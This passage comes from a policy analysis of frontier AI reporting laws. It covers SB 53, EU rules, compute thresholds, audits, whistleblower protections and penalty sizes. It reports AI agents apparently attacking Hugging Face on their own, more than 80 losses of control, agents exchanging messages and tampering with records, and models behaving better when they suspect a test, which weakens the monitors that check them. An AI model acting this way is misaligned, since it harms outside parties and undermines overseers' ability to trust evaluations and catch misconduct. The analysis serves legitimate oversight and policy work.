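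The California Attorney General and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company found out about the attack. The Attorney General says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August timeline, OpenAI says its own alert led staff to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. A dated report to the state would at least have recorded OpenAI's version at the time.

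Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, not under SB 53. He argues that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models in secure, closely monitored environments when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He wants court orders to make the company change its practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. SB 53 has a higher maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, but it is not much use against a company that had nothing to report under it.

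### Did the law fail?

SB 53, the country's first frontier AI law, failed at the first step of the disclosure chain, which is covering the activity. Six months after it took effect, it did not clearly apply to one of the first known cases of AI agents attacking an outside company on their own. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. Lawyers could have argued about that too, since SB 1047 also depended on whether an incident raised the risk of severe harm, but at least it did not require deception.

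The law's failure arguably did little harm, because the response to the attack probably achieved more than an incident report to an emergency office would have. OpenAI disclosed its involvement within a day of discovering it. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in the kinds of training and evaluation that led to the attack. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fifteen states demanded answers, and California went to court.

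But this doesn't show that voluntary disclosure is enough, because Hugging Face had already published its account and contacted law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly expect its role to stay secret. Incidents that no victim notices are a better test, and the record on those is much worse. OpenAI did not announce what its team saw in late May until the attack forced an investigation. The public learned about the German website from reporters and about the figure of more than 80 incidents from a lawsuit. KQED observed in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue without their developers mentioning it.

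Government officials were poorly informed even about this well-known incident. When it announced the fifteen states' demand, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. But the prototype behind most of the attack was for internal use only, so a rule that applies only from release would not have covered it.

### What should count as an incident?

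Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Critics were a little skeptical of the request because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Calvin teased the company about this history, but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

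OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems, or the messages they exchanged in May, because neither necessarily involved anyone else's data. If so, the state would not hear about warning signs inside the company until an outsider was at risk.

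Arnold and Llerena would go further and have companies report whatever is most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, including unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in dangerous fields, and safety or security failures. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody got hurt. Agencies would have the power to refine the definition as they learn, and to investigate when a first report lacks detail. To limit the burden, a company could file a simple notice at first and send the details after dealing with the emergency. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, would also define incidents more broadly than the states do.

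A wide definition will produce a lot of reports. OpenAI alone had more than 80 losses of control, and the British institute found 19 events in one evaluation. A small office could read a few hundred reports a year but could not investigate them all. METR's proposal, described in The Decoder, suits that problem. Companies would systematically log agents' misbehavior and study the most serious cases in depth to find out what motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do or at least review these studies. A law could require the log and give officials access to it, while keeping the short deadlines for cases where agents reach external systems or tamper with their own records.

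OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time for an amendment. California's Executive Order N-9-26 called for recommendations by November. If these include a lower reporting threshold, the legislature will still have to pass it, since a governor can't change a statute by order. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks.

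## How can a developer fill in the form and still reveal little?

A developer can comply with every state reporting law and still tell the public very little about its most capable model. Sometimes this is deliberate, as when a company words its safety framework so loosely that it could hardly break it. In other cases the company hasn't tried to avoid the rule, but the rule doesn't cover the models that worried lawmakers. An attorney general can pursue a company that evades the law, but only a legislature or regulator can change a rule that covers the wrong models.

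### Strong models below the threshold

The main problem with the compute thresholds is that they are poorly targeted. When Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4, 2026, Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish explained the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He accepted that publishing the figure would help competitors, but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

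Outsiders can only guess which models he meant. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's forum post, thinks several of the Opus models fall below 10^26 and the larger Mythos and Fable models probably don't.

Anthropic has probably trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, which would make it a frontier developer under California's SB 53, but many of the law's duties apply only to individual models above that threshold. If one of its Claude models took 8 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic would not have to give California a release report on it or a summary of the risks of using it internally. If that model deceived Anthropic, the company would not have to report the deception, because that category of incident covers only frontier models. New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

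The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would easily catch the same model. But Anthropic also said that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk would not cover any that used less than 10^25 either.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish also said the Hugging Face attack fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. That would be a separate obstacle from the narrow definition of an incident. But developers usually keep their compute figures secret, so it is hard to check whether OpenAI's models were below the threshold.

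None of this looks like evasion by Anthropic. The company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. That belief also makes the company look good to investors, and it had sold shares to the public two weeks before making the recommendation. But a company trying to avoid disclosure would be unlikely to propose a lower threshold.

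### Why compute became a worse guide

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that for several years a model's capability rose fairly predictably with the compute and data used in pretraining. Large runs needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators could regulate only the few companies that could afford them.

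Caputo warned in January 2025 that this was ending because pretraining seemed to be running out of good data. Pretraining hasn't stalled as he expected, at least so far, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. But he was right that a compute threshold would become less useful over time.

Better algorithms are one reason a model can fall outside the state laws. Suppose a developer finds a training recipe that gives the same result with a third of the compute, which is roughly the gain Nesov guesses the leading companies made in 2026. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations now needs 10^26. After a second gain of the same size, it needs about 3.3 × 10^25, and the state laws no longer apply to it, although it is as dangerous as before.

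Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies find these recipes by running many experiments before they commit to a big run. A hundred experiments of 2 × 10^24 operations each add up to 2 × 10^26, but no single model comes near any of the thresholds. Compute can also overstate how capable a model is. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

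Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and the student 3 × 10^25, a company could sell the student without a release report and keep the teacher for its own use. Most companies distill models because small ones are cheaper to run, so this reporting gap would exist even if nobody wanted to exploit it.

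The training that follows pretraining also seems to improve capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing doesn't prove that this shift caused the faster growth, but it fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which had similar pretraining but very different scores.

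Whether a law counts this later training can decide whether it covers a model at all. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

SB 53 covers the model because it counts the compute used in both pretraining and the second stage. A law that counted only pretraining would not cover it, because pretraining alone falls a tenth short of the threshold. On the cluster from the earlier examples, pretraining would take about 52 days, and the model would cross the threshold about six days into the second stage. The company could also stop the second stage after five days and release a model that SB 53 doesn't cover.

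Even the second number depends on what the developer counts. In reinforcement learning, a model might write ten attempts at a problem, and the developer then trains it on the best one. Writing an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about 6. If the attempts are equally long, writing all ten takes 20 units of computation and the training takes 6. A company that counted only the training would reduce its figure from 2 × 10^25 operations to about 4.6 × 10^24, and its total would be 9.46 × 10^25, below the threshold. SB 53 counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which plainly includes writing the attempts. But a company's lawyers might disagree, and officials would have to ask for the calculation to find out what the company had counted.

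Thresholds based on training compute exclude the compute a model uses when it answers. Yet a reasoning model given ten times as long to think can often solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. Caputo notes that only a very broad reading of the EU act's phrase about cumulative compute used for training would include the compute used for answering.

### Other ways to decide who reports

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives sensible criteria for the yearly review of SB 53's definitions. The test for coverage should be simple, knowable before training, and verifiable by outsiders. Each of the obvious triggers does badly on at least one of these criteria.

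| Trigger | Can the company tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually | Partly, from chips and electricity | Misses efficient models |
| Capability | It can only forecast | Yes, with access to the model | Depends on the tests and the testers' effort |
| Spending on a model | Roughly | Yes, with access to the accounts | Prices change, and companies choose how to allocate costs |
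| Size of the company | Yes | Mostly | Misses small companies with dangerous models |

Capability is the measure closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is the last one a developer learns. The EU act already lets the Commission classify a model as carrying systemic risk because of what it can do, whatever its compute. Caputo expected the compute threshold to decide most cases anyway, since the AI Office can't evaluate every general-purpose model to see which ones qualify. A capability trigger also gives the developer a reason to choose tests on which its model will do badly.

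A Michigan bill uses spending instead. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in total over the previous year, as long as at least one model had cost $5 million. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, while 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. The Michigan bill would therefore cover many models that California's law misses. But developers could dispute, for example, whether spending includes salaries and failed experiments, and a company that owns its chips can price them in several ways.

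A law could also apply to the company as a whole and cover all of its significant models, including distilled models and internal prototypes. Anthropic has already published company-wide figures on how it divides its compute, which could be one basis for such a rule. McCandlish likewise wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not just the size of single runs. Revenue is a poor measure of which companies to cover, however, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars may have nothing to sell yet.

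A company test combined with a low compute floor seems the best of these options. The floor would exempt trivial models, and a developer would have to become ten times as efficient at training to escape the rule. Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 operations for large developers is close to this. The floor would also need regular updating, which SB 53 makes difficult. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the department, so every change now needs a new statute. The EU act instead requires the Commission to keep its threshold up to date.

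### Duties that begin at release

Duties tied to release don't cover models that a company only uses internally, and Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to grow. Developers will probably be the first and most skilled users of their own models, and their internal models will usually be more capable than their public ones. Staff may also run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did when it tested how well its agents could hack.

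Companies often have good reasons to withhold a model, which may be too expensive to sell or too dangerous to release. A cautious developer that withholds a dangerous model therefore has to tell the public less than a careless one that releases it. Penalties for late reports would not change this.

Release dates are also somewhat arbitrary. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining their existing models and sell successive versions. If he is right, there may be no clear point when one model becomes another. Under SB 53, developers explain in their own frameworks when a modified model needs a new report. A company could make ten small updates that together amount to a new model and report on none of them. There is no public evidence that any company has done this.

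California has started to respond. On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed state standards with independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also called for wider incident reporting and more openness about the use of AI to develop AI. Most of this goes well beyond disclosure, and the legislature would have to turn it into law. But testing during training would at least produce information about a model while the company can still change its plans.

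### A reason not to look

California's confidential summaries cover only the assessments a developer has made, so a company that doesn't look for problems has none to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a rule gives developers an incentive to skip assessments, or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them.

Suppose a thorough assessment costs $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding something alarming. If it does, the company must tell the state, may have to delay a profitable use of the model, and has created a document that a plaintiff could use to prove what the company knew. A brief assessment costs $100,000 and has a 3 percent chance of finding the same problem. Both satisfy the reporting duty. A company that cares about safety will still want the thorough assessment, but the law gives it a reason to choose the brief one. Heart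 surgeons had a similar incentive when their death rates were published, and some improved their rates by turning away the sickest patients.

SB 53 limits this a little. It requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, so a company that never assessed them would probably be breaking its own published rules. But the company writes those rules and can decide how often and how thoroughly to assess those risks.

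A reporting law could discourage AI developers from running assessments whose results they would have to disclose. Nobody has shown that a developer canceled an assessment for this reason, and it would be difficult to show because the evidence would be a test that never happened. Requiring developers to report incidents could similarly discourage them from looking for incidents. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges it admitted to, but a company that monitored its agents less closely would have had fewer to disclose.

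Arnold and Llerena propose periodic reports with minimum contents. Each quarter, for example, a developer would have to list its most capable internal models, say what staff used them for, and report the results of a required set of tests. If it had run no tests, the report would have to say so, and an executive would have to sign it. METR has pointed out that developers also have an incentive to rush an assessment so that it doesn't delay a release, and regular deadlines would reduce that incentive too.

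An agency would have to revise the minimum list often as models improve. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports so that no firm suffers for finding a problem. This could make reports more candid, but it would remove one of the main benefits seen in the pollution studies, where managers improved after seeing how their plants compared with others.

### Short summaries of enormous datasets

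The EU act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using a template from the Commission, but it leaves the detail largely to the developer. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five of these summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI initiative, which got straight A's. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

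Blankvoort and colleagues could not grade OpenAI, Google or xAI because, as of March 2026, they had found no summaries from those companies. Some developers had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, which was far less than the template requires. The Commission could not yet enforce the duty, and Blankvoort and colleagues suspect the companies were taking advantage of this. If so, this was closer to noncompliance than to filling in the form while revealing little, and the number of companies without summaries may have changed now that the Commission can impose fines.

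Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a proper summary, rich companies can too. That is surely true of the labor involved, but a commercial developer has more to lose from what the summary reveals, since copyright owners could use it in court and rivals could copy the mix of data. An open project that already publishes its data risks much less by describing it. The five summaries also came from developers who were willing to publish before anyone could force them to, so they probably make compliance look easier than it would be for other developers.

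California's AB 2013 has the opposite problem. It requires developers to disclose many relevant things, including the data's sources, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer generated some of it artificially, but a company can truthfully address each one in a sentence. For example, "We use publicly available web data, licensed data and synthetic data" would describe almost any large language model. Several developers posted summaries, and Shen and colleagues found that the first ones were vague.

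Outsiders also have trouble checking a summary against the model. A model can absorb a book without ever reproducing a passage from it, so failing to extract the text is weak evidence that the book wasn't used. Shen and colleagues separate two questions: whether the developer used the data it listed, and whether it listed all the data it used. If a developer trained on 100 datasets and lists 60, a researcher with samples from those 60 may be able to confirm that the developer used them all. To discover the other 40, she would first have to guess what they were.

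Even a complete and accurate summary might not help much with catastrophic risk. It could usefully reveal that a developer had trained on virus genomes, but it would not show whether the model can plan an attack or hide its actions from its developer, abilities that may come mostly from reinforcement learning.

### Promises, deletions and favorable tests

SB 53 punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. One company might commit to testing every new model's effect on novices attempting biology tasks, with at least 40 participants, before any internal use. Another might commit only to "take appropriate steps to assess biological risk." If both run the test with 25 people, a month after internal use begins, only the first has broken the law.

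The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on ambiguous wording of this kind. Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of keeping a weaker framework for legal purposes than the one it advertises. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may help. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the decisions California still has to make in implementing SB 53 include how much detail to require and which companies to cover. A decision to accept vague frameworks would be hard to reverse once every developer had written one.

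A developer can also write a detailed document and delete the important parts. SB 53 allows redactions that protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided the company describes what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. These reasons can be legitimate, and an honest report on how a model could help build a weapon would need some deletions. But the most sensitive evidence is often the most informative. METR found this at Anthropic, where some deletions were difficult to describe without revealing what they hid.

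A developer can report only its most reassuring test results, which is harder for readers to notice than a blacked-out page. Suppose each test of a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of making it look safe by accident. A developer that runs five independent tests has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one such result, which it can then publish without falsifying anything. Developers can get a similar effect by giving the model little time, few attempts or poor tools, so that it fails at tasks it could manage with more help. Factories similarly lowered their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it.

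A popular measure can also reveal little even when the developer isn't trying to hide anything. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses, so a company required to publish "a measure of capability" could publish its loss curve and leave out the stage of training that taught the model to work as an agent. Regulators can prevent some of this by choosing the tests in advance and requiring the developer to report every run, including abandoned ones. They could also require the developer to state how much time and help the model had.

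### When the model suspects a test

An honest developer can run the right tests, publish everything and still mislead its readers, because some models behave differently when they detect signs of testing.

The effect on a published figure could be large. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks, but in only 0.1 percent of cases when it thinks it is in a test. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of the evaluation cases, the developer will measure:

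0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

The developer would truthfully report a rate of about 0.6 percent, even though the real rate was more than eight times as high. Running more cases of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that one new Claude model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behavior in the test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, though it is hard to tell how much weaker. The finding doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse without that suspicion.

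Developers can partly make up for unreliable tests by monitoring models in ordinary use, usually by having another AI model review the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who carried out the research, add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected when it described the danger in May.

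If this continues, incident reports will become less reliable along with test results, because a developer can report only the misbehavior it catches. Fewer reported incidents could mean that the models had improved or that the monitors were missing more. To tell which, officials would need to know how well the monitors work, for instance from trials in which staff plant known misbehavior and count how much the monitors find. A reporting law could require developers to disclose those detection rates alongside the incidents. It could also require them to report how often a model's output during each test mentioned that it might be a test, although this would miss any suspicion that did not appear in the output.

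## Who checks the reports, and what happens to a firm that misreports?

California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't assign anyone to check what developers write. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law more generously, as a system in which companies disclose and government bodies verify. The attorney general can investigate, but no state agency has a routine right to inspect a developer's records or test its models.

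A developer that misreports in California risks little money, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine companies far more. As of early December 2026, no authority in the United States or Europe appears to have fined a developer under the new reporting rules.

### Compute leaves a trail

Suppose a developer reports that a training run took 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, and that the finished model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. An official could check the first claim without relying on the developer. A run that size takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and other companies often keep records of both.

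A cloud company's bills might show that the developer rented the 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples for 70 days, long enough to carry out about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The reported figure could then be right only if the chips spent about a quarter of that time idle or on other work, and the official can ask the developer which. The official can also check the power company's meter readings. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster would draw 70 megawatts, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes.

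*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of this kind and help regulators verify what customers report. But cloud companies aren't neutral, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. A developer with its own data centers holds most of the records itself, although the companies that sell it chips and power have some too.

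Bills and meters also don't show what the chips were doing. The chips could have used the same 70 days to train one large model, run a hundred small experiments or answer customers' questions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to tell these apart. Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights it was holding, and the developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the resulting weights match the logged fingerprints.

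Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a secret run used 5,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. But inspectors would need a complete list of the company's chips, and none of the frontier AI laws requires either the list or the logs.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on December 7 that would make leading developers publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety work and advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. They could probably confirm the total computing power, but the division depends on what the company counts as safety work, since some techniques serve both purposes.

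To check the claim about biological weapons, someone has to examine the model and the tests behind the claim. Even perfect compute figures would not show whether it is true.

### What an auditor can confirm

A compliance audit can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, with as many participants as it reported, and that the published results match the raw data. An adequacy audit, which assesses whether those tests were good enough to rule out a danger, is much harder. A company with a weak safety framework could easily pass a compliance audit.

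California enacted two laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved "independent verification organizations," with approval criteria due by May 1, 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit will be relevant to liability but won't settle it. This gives developers some reason to volunteer, particularly those that expect to pass. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state to pass a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia.

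Audits may become mandatory. Governor Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing in November, and Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. As introduced in July, it would require both kinds of audit. An outside auditor would check every year whether each "large" developer had complied with its own safety framework. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

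"Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The organization would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would also cover models the company used only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

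These rules would fix some of the problems METR faced at Anthropic. The verification organization would have a legal right to unredacted records and would have to describe any important limits on its access. Officials could read the full report and challenge redactions in the public version.

But developers would still choose and pay the people who check them. For the yearly audit, the bill forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it bans fees that depend on the result. The Commerce Department would write the independence rules for verification organizations. Only a handful of companies would count as very large, so an organization that upset one of them could lose much of its business. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) points out that evaluators now typically work on behalf of the companies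 whose systems they audit.

The bill would also make verification organizations almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, whereas accountants can be liable for the accounts they certify. A verification organization could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The risk of losing a license gives these organizations an incentive to check carefully, but the penalty would come only after the failure.

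The bill's definition of adequate protection may be its weakest point. Protection would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects $20 billion in benefits from a model, and the auditor thinks the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. At 5 percent, the expected loss would be $25 billion and the model would fail, but nobody has a method precise enough to tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance.

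### Government tests and subpoenas

Government testers can examine the model itself rather than rely on the company's report. If they get the model to break into a well-defended network, it has that ability, whatever the company reported. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it may have needed more time or recognized the test. Testers also need to know that they have the same model the company is using. A digital fingerprint of the weights could confirm this if the company let someone compare it with the running system.

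The EU's code of practice relies partly on private testers. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already evaluated. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, which is generous by the industry's standards but short for examining a system that may have taken a year to build.

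Subpoenas can reveal what tests can't, such as who knew about a problem, when they knew and what they decided to do. But an attorney general needs some reason to start looking, and a company may answer slowly or incompletely, as California alleges OpenAI has done. A subpoena also can't produce the results of a test nobody ran. The European Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect information, which is a useful extra power.

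The FRONTIER bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security without subpoena power. That official could order extra assessments of very large developers and read the verification organizations' files. For other developers, the office would depend mainly on what they and their auditors chose to report.

### Who can safely report a problem?

An employee who notices that a report leaves out a worrying test needs to be able to tell someone without losing her job. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

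Critics say lawmakers weakened California's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments also removed contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that a protected whistleblower who sues can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees. These remedies are poor compensation for someone who may never work at a leading AI company again.

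"Illusion" is too strong a word, though. As Kodama and Chen point out, an older California law protects any employee in the state who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law, including SB 53. It would protect a salesperson who told the attorney general that her company had published a false test result.

Whistleblower protection has a gap for dangers that break no law, and SB 53 requires so little that an employee can see something frightening that isn't a violation. If an engineer on OpenAI's training team had seen the agents exchanging messages in May and wanted to tell the state, the older law might not have applied, because the messages probably weren't a reportable incident. If managing risk wasn't part of the engineer's job, SB 53's special protection wouldn't have applied either.

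A federal draft from June 2026 would have protected both employees and contractors who reported violations of federal law on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER bill has no such protection. It would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially, but it wouldn't stop an employer from firing an employee for doing so. In Europe, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online tool for their reports.

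Paying whistleblowers could also help. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which probably wouldn't persuade a highly paid researcher to risk her career.

A whistleblower sees only part of a company and may misunderstand what she sees, so her tip doesn't prove that a report is false. But an investigator can use it to decide which documents to demand.

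### New York City's missing hiring audits

New York City has a disclosure law that leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have the tools independently audited for racial and sex bias and post a summary online. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the tool.

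Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18, under 5 percent, and notices telling applicants about automated tools from 13. An outsider can't tell whether each of the other employers broke the law, didn't use an automated tool, or decided that its tool didn't count.

The city wasn't looking very hard for violations either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the rules. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

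Employers also had good reasons to stay silent. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day can count as a separate violation. An audit that revealed bias could give rejected applicants evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit.

AI developers know how much compute they used, while outsiders mostly have to guess. A model without a release report may be exempt, or its developer may be ignoring the law. One inexpensive fix would be to require every sizable developer to list each year the models it considers exempt and explain why. An official could check a few of the explanations, and a prosecutor can more easily prove that a written statement is false than prove what a missing one should have contained.

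### How big would the fine have to be?

A company that cares only about money will report honestly when:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from silence

Here is an example with invented figures. A developer can release a model on schedule and earn an extra $500 million by hiding a dangerous test result. The authorities have a 50 percent chance of finding out, and if they do, the violation has lasted 90 days by then. The developer's worldwide revenue is $40 billion a year. The table counts the concealment as a single violation and uses the maximum fine.

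| Rule | Maximum penalty | Fine in the example | Expected fine at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| FRONTIER bill, reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million | $45 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | $600 million |

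Only the European fine exceeds the $500 million gain. For California's fine to match it, the state would have to prove 1,000 separate violations and get the maximum for each.

New York's legislature originally passed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to CCIA, a technology industry association. The final act lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. California's lawmakers also cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million in the late amendments. Illinois's SB 315 also uses civil penalties, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

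The FRONTIER bill also contains a penalty of $10 million a day, but it wouldn't apply to this developer because that penalty is for violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Even if Congress extended it to false reports, the expected fine in the example would be 0.5 × 90 × $10 million, or $450 million, which is still less than the gain.

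Authorities also have to prove a violation after they detect it. If they have a 50 percent chance of discovering the concealment and a 60 percent chance of then winning in court, the chance of a fine is 30 percent. The expected European fine falls to $360 million, and hiding the result becomes profitable again. Proof may be especially difficult in California, where another late amendment exempted false statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

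Besides paying a fine, a company caught misreporting could lose customers, staff and the trust of investors. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1 percent fall in the share price costs shareholders $5 billion, ten times the gain in the example. If exposure would cost that much, any probability of detection above 10 percent would be enough to deter concealment, even without a fine. This fits the evidence from workplace safety, where some employers feared a press release more than a penalty.

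However, misreporting hurts a firm's reputation only if someone finds out. In this example, raising the chance of detection from 5 to 15 percent would deter misreporting far more than raising California's fine tenfold. Lawmakers who want honest reports should probably spend more effort on inspectors and whistleblowers than on the size of the fine.

### How Cruise lost its permit

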